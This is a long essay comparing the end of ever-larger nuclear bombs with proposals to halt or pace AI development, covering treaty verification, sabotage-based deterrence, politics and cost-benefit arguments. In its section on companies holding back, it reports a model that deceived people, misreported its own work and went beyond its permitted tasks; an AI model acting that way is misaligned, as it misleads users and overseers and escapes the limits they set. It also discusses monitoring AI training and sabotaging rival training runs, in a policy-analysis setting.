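Norris Bradbury, who ran the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the same committee the argument that eventually prevailed. He asked what else the United States needed at the top of the range if it could routinely make 3-megaton warheads that were easy to deliver, and he wanted designers to work on smaller weapons. This was seven years before the Soviet test, so at least one senior weapons scientist had lost interest in bigger bombs long before any treaty.

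### The bomb of October 1961

The Soviet Union had first tried to build a giant bomb in 1956, with a planned yield of 20 to 30 megatons. Its scientists couldn't predict how far the blast and fallout would travel, so officials postponed the test and later had the bomb dismantled, leaving only its enormous casing.

In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to end a three-year pause in nuclear testing. He had few missiles that could reach the United States, while American weapons were stationed around the Soviet borders. When a scientist suggested a 100-megaton bomb, he eagerly took up the idea. A team under the physicist Andrei Sakharov designed and built the bomb in four months, using an existing casing. The bomb weighed about 27 tonnes and was too big to fit inside the bomber, which carried it underneath.

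Sakharov had the bomb tested at half its designed yield. In most hydrogen bombs, neutrons from the fusion fuel split uranium in the last stage, and this fission supplies at least half the energy and most of the fallout. Sakharov replaced that uranium with lead, so only about 3% of the energy came from fission. He had calculated that every megaton, even from a "clean" bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over 8,000 years by producing radioactive carbon in the air. By that estimate, the 50-megaton test caused about 330,000 deaths, and a 100-megaton test would have caused twice as many. Khrushchev gave a different reason in public, saying that a full-strength test might break the country's own windows.

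The bomb exploded over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October. The fireball was nearly six miles across and the cloud rose 42 miles. American estimates of the yield went as high as 63 megatons. *The possibility of bigger bangs* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts that when an American scientist asked Yuri Trutnev, one of the bomb's designers, about the yield decades later, Trutnev answered, "Sig, it doesn't matter". He was right about the blast, because the destruction would have reached only about 8% further at 63 megatons than at 50.

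### Ten times the energy, twice the reach

A blast wave has to push through a volume of air, and that volume grows with the cube of the distance. The distance to which a bomb does a given level of damage therefore grows only with the cube root of its yield:

R₂ = R₁ × (Y₂ ÷ Y₁)^(1/3)

The distance at which a bomb does a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of its yield. According to Wellerstein, a 10-megaton bomb exploded at the best height does medium damage out to 9.4 miles. The cube root of 10 is about 2.15, so a 100-megaton bomb does the same damage out to 20.3 miles. The areas are about 278 and 1,295 square miles, so ten times the yield damages only about 4.6 times the area. Ten 10-megaton bombs would cover about 2,780 square miles, more than twice as much as the single large one, though somewhat less if the attacker overlapped the circles to leave no gaps.

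The advantage grows as the bombs get smaller. The table divides 100 megatons in different ways and uses the same formula throughout.

| How 100 megatons is divided | Reach of each bomb | Total area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bomb of 100 megatons | 20.3 miles | 1,300 square miles |
| 10 bombs of 10 megatons | 9.4 miles | 2,800 square miles |
| 100 bombs of 1 megaton | 4.4 miles | 6,000 square miles |
| 1,000 bombs of 100 kilotons | 2.0 miles | 12,900 square miles |

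People have often misstated this comparison. Wellerstein's article calls a 100-megaton bomb only a little more than twice as damaging as a 10-megaton one, which is true of distance but not of area. When a reader pointed this out, Wellerstein replied that military planners care more about distance, because it tells them how far a bomb can miss and still destroy its target. That is fair for a missile silo, but area matters more for a city. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* also understated the larger bomb's damage in August 1963, when it reported that two well-placed 10-megaton warheads could do almost as much damage as one of 100 megatons, though by area they would do less than half as much.

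The argument is also weaker for fire than for blast. Heat spreads out over the surface of a sphere, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which a bomb starts fires grows with the square root of its yield, and the burned area grows in proportion to the yield. One 100-megaton bomb could burn the same area as ten 10-megaton bombs, although haze and the curve of the Earth would reduce the area it burned. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, accepted that a very large weapon exploding at high altitude could cause fires over hundreds of square miles. He still preferred several smaller weapons, because an enemy would find it harder to shoot them all down.

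### Weight and accuracy

A bomb's weight grows roughly in line with its yield, so an air force that can lift one 100-megaton bomb can usually lift about ten 10-megaton bombs. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy in October 1961 that an American 100-megaton bomb would weigh about 14 tonnes, half as much as the Soviet weapon. That would still have strained a B-52, the largest American bomber.

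McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that the huge missiles needed to carry very large warheads would be hard to hide, move or protect, according to Time. A country that relied on them might lose them all in a surprise attack, so they were poor weapons for retaliation, the main purpose of the American force. Hundreds of smaller missiles in separate concrete silos were much harder to destroy.

Better accuracy then removed much of the remaining reason for high yields. A warhead must land close enough to a hardened target for the blast there to be strong enough to destroy it. The distance at which the blast is strong enough grows with the cube root of yield, so the yield needed grows with the cube of the miss distance. A warhead that lands 20% closer needs only about half the yield (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The Pentagon used this rule in 1963, treating a 20% gain in accuracy as equal to doubling the warhead's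 yield. American missiles of the early 1960s typically missed by a mile or more, and by the 1980s the best missed by about 100 metres. Under the same rule, that improvement was equivalent to multiplying the yield by roughly 4,000.

Missile accuracy explains very well why nobody went back to giant bombs in the 1970s, but much less about 1957 to 1963, when missiles were still inaccurate and American generals were asking for giant bombs.

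### Two presidents and the generals

General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton bomb his top priority in 1957. He wanted it for use against cities and bunkers inside mountains. Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission, appealed directly to President Eisenhower against it on moral grounds.

Murray proposed a pause in tests above 100 kilotons in his *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission (Murray)* of March 1955. He argued partly from American self-interest, since the United States was well ahead in large weapons and a pause would preserve its lead. A pause might also stop other countries from acquiring such weapons. Critics answered that the Soviet Union would accept the limit and then press to lower it to zero, which they called a "toboggan slide". Murray thought negotiators could prevent that.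 In October 1956 he went further and asked Eisenhower to negotiate a 100-kiloton limit with inspections, and to consider ending American multi-megaton tests without waiting for an agreement.

Eisenhower didn't adopt the plan, but he asked the Pentagon and the AEC to study the 60-megaton bomb. They concluded that developing it was probably "not appropriate", mostly because they expected bad publicity at home and abroad. They rejected Murray's moral argument, reasoning that large bombs raised the same moral questions as any other weapon of mass destruction. Power's command kept pressing for the bomb and hoped to test it in 1958, but Eisenhower's 15-megaton cap on that year's Pacific test series ruled that out.

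Bad publicity came mainly from fallout. After *Lucky Dragon*, the public in many countries turned against nuclear tests, and Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Fallout also troubled the military. In 1958 the Air Force asked about bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons, and its staff decided that a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but wasn't desirable, because its fallout might spread beyond the enemy's borders and it might be impossible to test.

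The Soviet test revived the idea. The White House said that 50-megaton weapons offered no essential military advantage, while the AEC asked its laboratories what it would take to build one. A scientist at the Sandia laboratory said in early 1962 that the military would like a few in the stockpile even though "no known targets justify such weapons". In February 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended starting work immediately. McNamara tentatively decided in March to go ahead, subject to Kennedy's approval.

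The generals had military reasons as well as prestige in mind. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, summarised them for Kennedy that spring. Soviet targets were becoming more numerous and better protected, and American planners didn't know exactly where some of them were. *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, May 20* (Kaysen, 1963) also lists "psychological and political advantages". Kaysen noted that the AEC had been unenthusiastic about the idea and that word of such a large programme was bound to leak. Seaborg insisted that the president decide, and Kennedy ordered a review.

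### The test ban of 1963

While that review was under way, American, British and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how to check for underground ones, which look much like small earthquakes on a seismograph. Burr and Montford report that the Americans lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil to perhaps five or six, while Khrushchev would allow two or three at most. So in July 1963 the three countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.

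That compromise happened to rule out tests of the largest bombs. An underground test must contain its whole fireball, and the fireball of a 50-megaton bomb has a radius of about three miles, deeper than any mine. The AEC advised that it could keep improving most weapons through underground tests, but not very high-yield ones. Wellerstein writes that the United States could have either superbombs or a Limited Test Ban Treaty.

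Kennedy chose the treaty because he wanted to end the fallout and, above all, hoped to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to the 15 to 25 countries he feared might have them by the 1970s. McNamara, who had asked for a very high-yield bomb in March, told the Senate in August that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Some officials thought the choice had serious drawbacks. *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone* concluded that a test ban would put the United States at a disadvantage in strategic weapons. Another paper from that summer, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, warned that the Soviet Union probably knew things about 10- to 100-megaton weapons that Americans didn't. The treaty was more than a gesture, because Kennedy accepted that lead and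 gave up a chance to catch up in a field his own military had just called important.

But the treaty banned only tests, and McNamara told senators that the United States could build a 50- to 60-megaton bomb for the B-52 without testing it. Secret papers from the following year give the reasons it never did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) withdrew their request for the bomb, partly because designers couldn't get much more yield for a given weight without testing in the atmosphere. They wanted the money spent on research into better designs instead. McGeorge Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, told President Johnson that the Pentagon and the AEC now advised against the bomb. A B-52 could already carry two of the largest existing bombs, and one bigger bomb wasn't different enough to justify the expense. Censors removed the yields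 from Bundy's memo, but two Mark 41s would have had a combined yield of about 50 megatons.

The US government also prepared to test bombs of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days of a Soviet breach of the treaty. Sandia built two casings, one the largest that would fit in a B-52 and the other so large that the bomb bay doors had to be removed. Crews practised dropping them. The preparations lasted about a decade, until Sandia gave its special transporter to NASA in 1976.

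A direct limit on yield came only in 1974, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which restricted underground tests to 150 kilotons. This was close to the figure Murray had proposed 18 years earlier. The treaty ruled out tests like the bomb of about 5 megatons that the United States had exploded under an Alaskan island in 1971. It did not remove larger warheads that the two countries had already tested, and it can't explain why yields had stopped growing 13 years earlier. The limit was hard to police because seismologists could estimate a yield only to within about a factor of two, and for years American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. The treaty formally took effect only in 1990, after negotiators had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

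### How much of it was a decision

Soviet behaviour is the best evidence that military interest had faded. The 1963 treaty didn't stop the Soviet Union from building the 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev said it already had one, and the half-strength test had shown that the design worked. The Soviet Union put warheads of up to 25 megatons on its largest missiles but never deployed the 100-megaton bomb in any numbers. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France into the 1970s and China until 1980, but neither came anywhere near 50 megatons. If the treaty had been the main limit on yields, at least one of these countries would probably have gone higher.

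The American record is more mixed. Eisenhower and Kennedy each turned down a bomb that senior commanders still wanted, partly because of public opinion. The treaty may also have caused some of the commanders' later loss of interest. In 1962 Livermore tested a new concept called RIPPLE, which promised very high fusion yields from fairly light packages. Kaysen's paper estimated that atmospheric tests might double the yield of an American superbomb. If those tests had gone ahead, designers might have made giant bombs light enough for missiles, which would have weakened the main practical objection to them. In 1964 the Pentagon was still convinced that such bombs were "significantly superior" against deep bunkers.

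Military convenience seems to have done more than agreement to end the pursuit of giant weapons. Smaller weapons could do nearly every job that the giant ones could, usually better, so both governments gave up little by stopping. Political decisions mattered most between 1957 and 1963, when they kept the United States from building a weapon that its generals wanted but didn't need. The treaty then made it harder for designers to find new reasons for wanting it. Wellerstein, more harshly, thinks neither country "shied away from the shocking megatonnage", and that giant bombs lost out because they were harder to use and made the arms race look ridiculous.

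### Smaller bombs, larger arsenals

Neither government treated the end of giant bombs as a reason to reduce its destructive power. The American stockpile peaked at about 20,000 megatons in 1960, equal to 400 of the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union tested the next year. In August 1963, as the Senate was considering the treaty, Time reported that the number of warheads on America's strategic alert forces had doubled in two years. According to Asterisk, the two superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other at the end of the Cold War.

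American megatonnage fell a long way, to under 5,000 in the early 1990s and about 2,000 by 2021. But smaller bombs destroy more area per megaton, so the area the stockpile could destroy fell by a smaller proportion. If the stockpile had been 2,000 ten-megaton bombs in 1960 and 20,000 hundred-kiloton bombs in 2021, its megatonnage would have fallen by 90% but the area it could destroy by only about half. The real stockpiles were more varied, and the 2021 one had far fewer than 20,000 warheads, so the actual reduction in area was larger.

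Arms control didn't close the gap either. In 1972 the superpowers agreed for the first time to limit their long-range missiles, but the limit applied to launchers, not warheads, and both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile.

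## Whether societies could agree to stop short

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count only the launchers. Governments negotiating about AI would also be able to agree only on what they could check, and their companies would push ahead with everything else. Supporters of a limit still cite the fact that nuclear yields stopped growing as evidence that rivals can stop at all.

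### Five premises borrowed from the bomb

Supporters of stopping short who apply the history of nuclear yields to AI have to assume five things that were roughly true of giant bombs: extra capability stops being useful at some point, governments can measure it as a single number, they can detect violations from far away, few actors can build the banned technology, and giving it up means losing little.

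Extra yield lost its value because many smaller warheads did nearly every job better. Some uses of AI are similar. A company that wants its invoices processed gains nothing from a model that can prove theorems, and a larger model usually costs more per request. But in research, finance and war, people compete, and a slightly better system can beat a slightly worse one. Nobody has found a level at which more ability stops helping in those fields. AI companies also use their best models to build better ones, whereas a larger bomb didn't help anyone design the next bomb. If many copies of a modest model did replace larger models, the danger would shift to the number of copies, much as the superpowers kept adding warheads after yields stopped growing.

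Yield is also a single quantity that physicists everywhere measure in the same way, whereas AI capability is many quantities that improve at different rates. The obvious single measure, training compute, becomes less accurate every year because the same amount of compute produces more capable systems. An imprecise measure doesn't have to ruin an agreement. The superpowers mostly accepted the 150-kiloton limit even though seismologists could only roughly estimate yields. But the seismologists' error stayed about the same size from year to year, while the error in a compute limit grows.

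An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb within a week of the test in 1949. AI training releases nothing like that. When OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, outsiders learned of the result because the company announced it. A large data centre can be detected from its electricity use, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need roughly 130 megawatts, as much as a small city, but the electricity use doesn't show what the chips are doing. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that a half-built nuclear power station is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine.

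The analogy is strongest on the number of actors. Only two countries could have built a 50-megaton bomb in 1963. Today a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train a frontier model, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips. But other developers are close behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

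The United States gave up little by stopping in the 1960s, because its generals could do without the bomb. AI companies would lose a great deal of money by stopping. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The company would therefore have to pay more than $400 billion even if it were barred from training better models.

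AI clearly shares only one of the five features, the small number of actors, and that may not last. The case of nuclear yields shows that rivals can leave a dangerous technology alone when it is of little use to them. It is poor evidence that rivals will give up something they both badly want, so a treaty on AI would have to rest on fear of the technology.

The nuclear comparison can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use it and found that much of its value lies in warnings about what fails. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could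 destroy the other. China would probably see an American proposal to freeze AI while America leads much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

### Technologies that people left alone

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects many cases besides nuclear yields in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Concern about risk explains some of these cases, but cost, infighting and accident explain others.

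Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. Unbuilt technologies leave few records, and historians tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. People can also overestimate restraint, since a list of cases in which people stopped doesn't show how often they carried on, and a secret programme looks like restraint until somebody exposes it.

He also names three features that seem to have helped: the technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. AI earns money at every step and many institutions control it, but public dislike of it has grown since he wrote, so it may now have the third feature.

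AI Impacts, which studies how societies treat new technologies, looked for harder cases, in which people gave up something of great value. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined three:

| Technology | What people gave up, by AI Impacts' estimate | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the Earth deliberately (geoengineering) | Benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists opposed even research |
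| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives in some countries | Bans, and safety rules that made US plants about ten times as expensive |
| Infecting vaccine volunteers on purpose | COVID-19 vaccines perhaps a month earlier | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases, especially where regulators backed them. Regulators have a reason to be strict, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. But norms among scientists can be fragile. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than 20-fold within two years.

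AI Impacts gives two good reasons for doubting that the same would happen with AI. First, the benefits in these cases went mostly to the public, not to companies. Pfizer would have gained little by releasing its vaccine a month earlier, whereas an AI company expects to profit from a better model. Second, the harm from most technologies grows with the amount people build. A country that allows half as many reactors has roughly half the accident risk, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a global disaster, so a norm that stopped nine out of ten AI developers might still fail.

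The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a formal agreement can fail. The United States gave up its own offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme in secret, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian medical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

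Several of the conditions that made this possible also apply to AI. Weapons research looked like vaccine research from outside, and forbidden AI research would look like ordinary software work. A secret lead was also worth having, as it would be in AI. The main difference is equipment. Biologists could grow anthrax in fermenters that any drug company might own, but developers can't yet train a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips.

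### What inspectors would have to check

Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around those chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, and a technical body would check that nobody broke the training cap of 10^24 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the checking into three tasks: finding the chips, confirming that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirming that test results are genuine.

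Police and intelligence agencies would do most of the work of finding the chips. They could combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from insiders. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Scher and colleagues insist on finding the old ones too, since each government would otherwise assume that the other was hiding some. The smallest groups of chips would be nearly impossible to find. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored buildings, draw about as much power as eight electric kettles.

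Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would begin with permanent physical access to data centres while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls inside the chips to distinguish running a model from training one. Inspectors would check the methods used in permitted medium-sized training against an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

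Confirming test results matters if a treaty limits what AI models can do and not just compute. If a government reported that its new model had failed every test for dangerous abilities, its rival would want proof that the testers had used the real model and tried hard to bring out those abilities. The testing problems that METR already faces would then become diplomatic disputes.

Checking the ban on research into better training methods would be the most intrusive part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, suggests that governments might also prohibit work on decentralised training, which would let developers spread a training run over many small sites that inspectors couldn't watch. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens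 of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate is a year old, and AI agents now do much of the work. Interviews wouldn't cover that work, so inspectors would also need records of what agents had done on permitted chips.

Even perfect inspection wouldn't stop a country that openly left the treaty. A country that left with a million H100-class chips and used them a third of the time could finish a training run 1,000 times above the MIRI cap in about five weeks. That wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence, because the research would have stopped too, but it would leave other governments very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might extend the warning to a decade or more, but decided to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI. They propose responding to open violations with sanctions and then, if necessary,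 action to disrupt the project.

In November 2025, they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They also warned that if developers trained a system that could largely automate AI research before governments adopted the plan, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI had helped to double the pace at Anthropic, which suggests that such a system is getting close.

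### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can't agree to stop short of superintelligence might still deter each other from building it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. The three recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They argue that MAIM largely describes the current situation.

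Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is somewhat plausible. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, and a state that believed its rival was about to gain total power would have strong reason to sabotage them. MAIM also requires no treaty or trust.

Critics point out that nuclear deterrence rests on punishing an attack that nobody could miss, while sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, against a project whose progress outsiders can barely see, at a threshold that nobody has defined. Suppose two rivals assess each other's projects every month, with a 1% chance each time that one of them wrongly concludes the other is about to succeed. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. But a state that waited for certainty might act too late, because a project could pass through the dangerous stage in months.

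Past sabotage has usually delayed programmes rather than ended them. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a larger weapons programme in secret. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. An AI developer could likewise recover from sabotage if it kept copies of its model in several places. Hatz also describes an opposing proposal, in which AI powers coexist by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks their data centres. If such threats were credible, MAIM would no longer be an effective deterrent.

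The threat of sabotage might work best as a reason to negotiate. A government would find inspections less intrusive if it expected cyberattacks on its power stations without them.

### Where the politics stand

More people with power over AI support slowing down than support stopping. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is much less than the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence had called for. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing that anyone should slow down yet, and thinks this helped the letter gain so much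 support.

Sam Altman didn't sign, but he said at the time that the industry might have to slow down. According to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), he wanted a way to do it that wouldn't look like collusion between companies or regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, which is one reason the companies need a government to be involved.

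The same report mentions that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked the release of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds. Both companies complied voluntarily until officials reversed the orders. So an American government can hold back a finished model, although blocking its release doesn't stop the company from using it internally.

The Trump administration doesn't want a general slowdown. Dario Amodei called for one in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Trump then called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a joint commitment at the White House, but it was voluntary and non-binding.

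Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks before training, admit outside testers, and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. They would have to meet safety standards before going further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

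A 75-day wait would give testers time but might hardly slow research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last one did. The wait would reduce the average gain to about 12%, so research would go only about 7% slower than without it. If each model helped far more than the last, the wait would slow the company's research much more, and the company would have a stronger motive to evade the rule.

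Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that no regulator can reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so government approval could make companies look respectable while they continued dangerously. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked the essay but not Anthropic's record, because the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was much weaker. Casar renewed his call for a full ban. He had already named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would fall between the plan and a full ban, since people could still work on improving AI.

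Relations between the United States and China show the same split between managing risks and giving up an advantage. In September Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more. A country with that lead could pause for several months more easily than one without it, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to share anything.

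In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that this would not affect their competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese state media reported that Xi spoke more broadly of ensuring that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding.

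In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Amodei supports such controls and wants Congress to pass three more bills on chips and chip-making equipment (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Export controls could help a treaty, because officials learn where chips go. They may also make a treaty less likely, since Chinese leaders can reasonably see a proposal to limit compute as another way of keeping China behind. Bessent said that China was building its own chip industry but was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a few American allies will no longer control the supply chain that makes chips traceable.

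### What the public wants

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). In September, Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar plan and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

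A CBS News survey that month found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the country had to develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). These answers are compatible with support for a limit, because a person can want better medical software and no superintelligence, which is roughly what supporters of a limit propose. But the Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% may include many people who wanted only one of them. Most voters also probably haven't had to weigh a limit against its possible downsides, such as a fall in the value of their pensions.

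### Companies that held back

Companies have delayed models without any law requiring it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived people more than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

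OpenAI made a real sacrifice in a competitive market when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that many customers might have tolerated. But the sacrifice was narrow. OpenAI kept refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Holding back a product whose faults you expect to fix is much easier than giving up a capability for good.

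Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The National quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is less than half of METR's latest doubling time for AI capability, so rivals might not gain much from the delay. Neither case shows what a company would do if holding back meant losing its place at the frontier.

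### What stopping would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many of them. Starting from this point, Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a patient who will die without it. The paper considers only what people alive now stand to gain or lose.

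It supposes that people have 40 more years to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it now carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33%. So the result depends heavily on whether superintelligence could defeat ageing, and no one has shown that it could.

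Comparing "now" with "never" also leaves out waiting for safer methods. A year's wait costs each person a 1-in-40 chance of dying first and buys a lower risk of catastrophe. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and k the continuous yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In a simple version of Bostrom's model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

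(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the stopping point is about 19%. The table shows the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none | 25 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
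| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research often makes waiting pointless, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom's tables give delays of less than ten years in most cases. He would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Some replies accept the arithmetic but change its inputs. If ordinary medicine, helped by AI below the limit, doubled the remaining 40 years of life to 80, the best delay in the 10% row for a 50% risk would rise from 9 years to about 15. Other replies object to counting only living people. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. Unlike a patient choosing surgery, a company that builds superintelligence also chooses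 for everyone else, including people who would refuse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and wonders whether he will live to 65, calls the paper's support for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would also give up useful AI, hurt financial markets and end the American lead. The losses depend on where the limit is set. A ban on training anything above 10^24 FLOP would freeze general models near their present level but permit narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A limit just below superintelligence would allow most medical research and most new products, but leave less room for error.

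To enforce an agreement, governments would track chips, watch data centres and question scientists about their work, and a government that wanted to control its citizens could use the same powers to do so. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold more power than any government has had. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it offers citizens no way to end the inspections if the danger turns out to be small.

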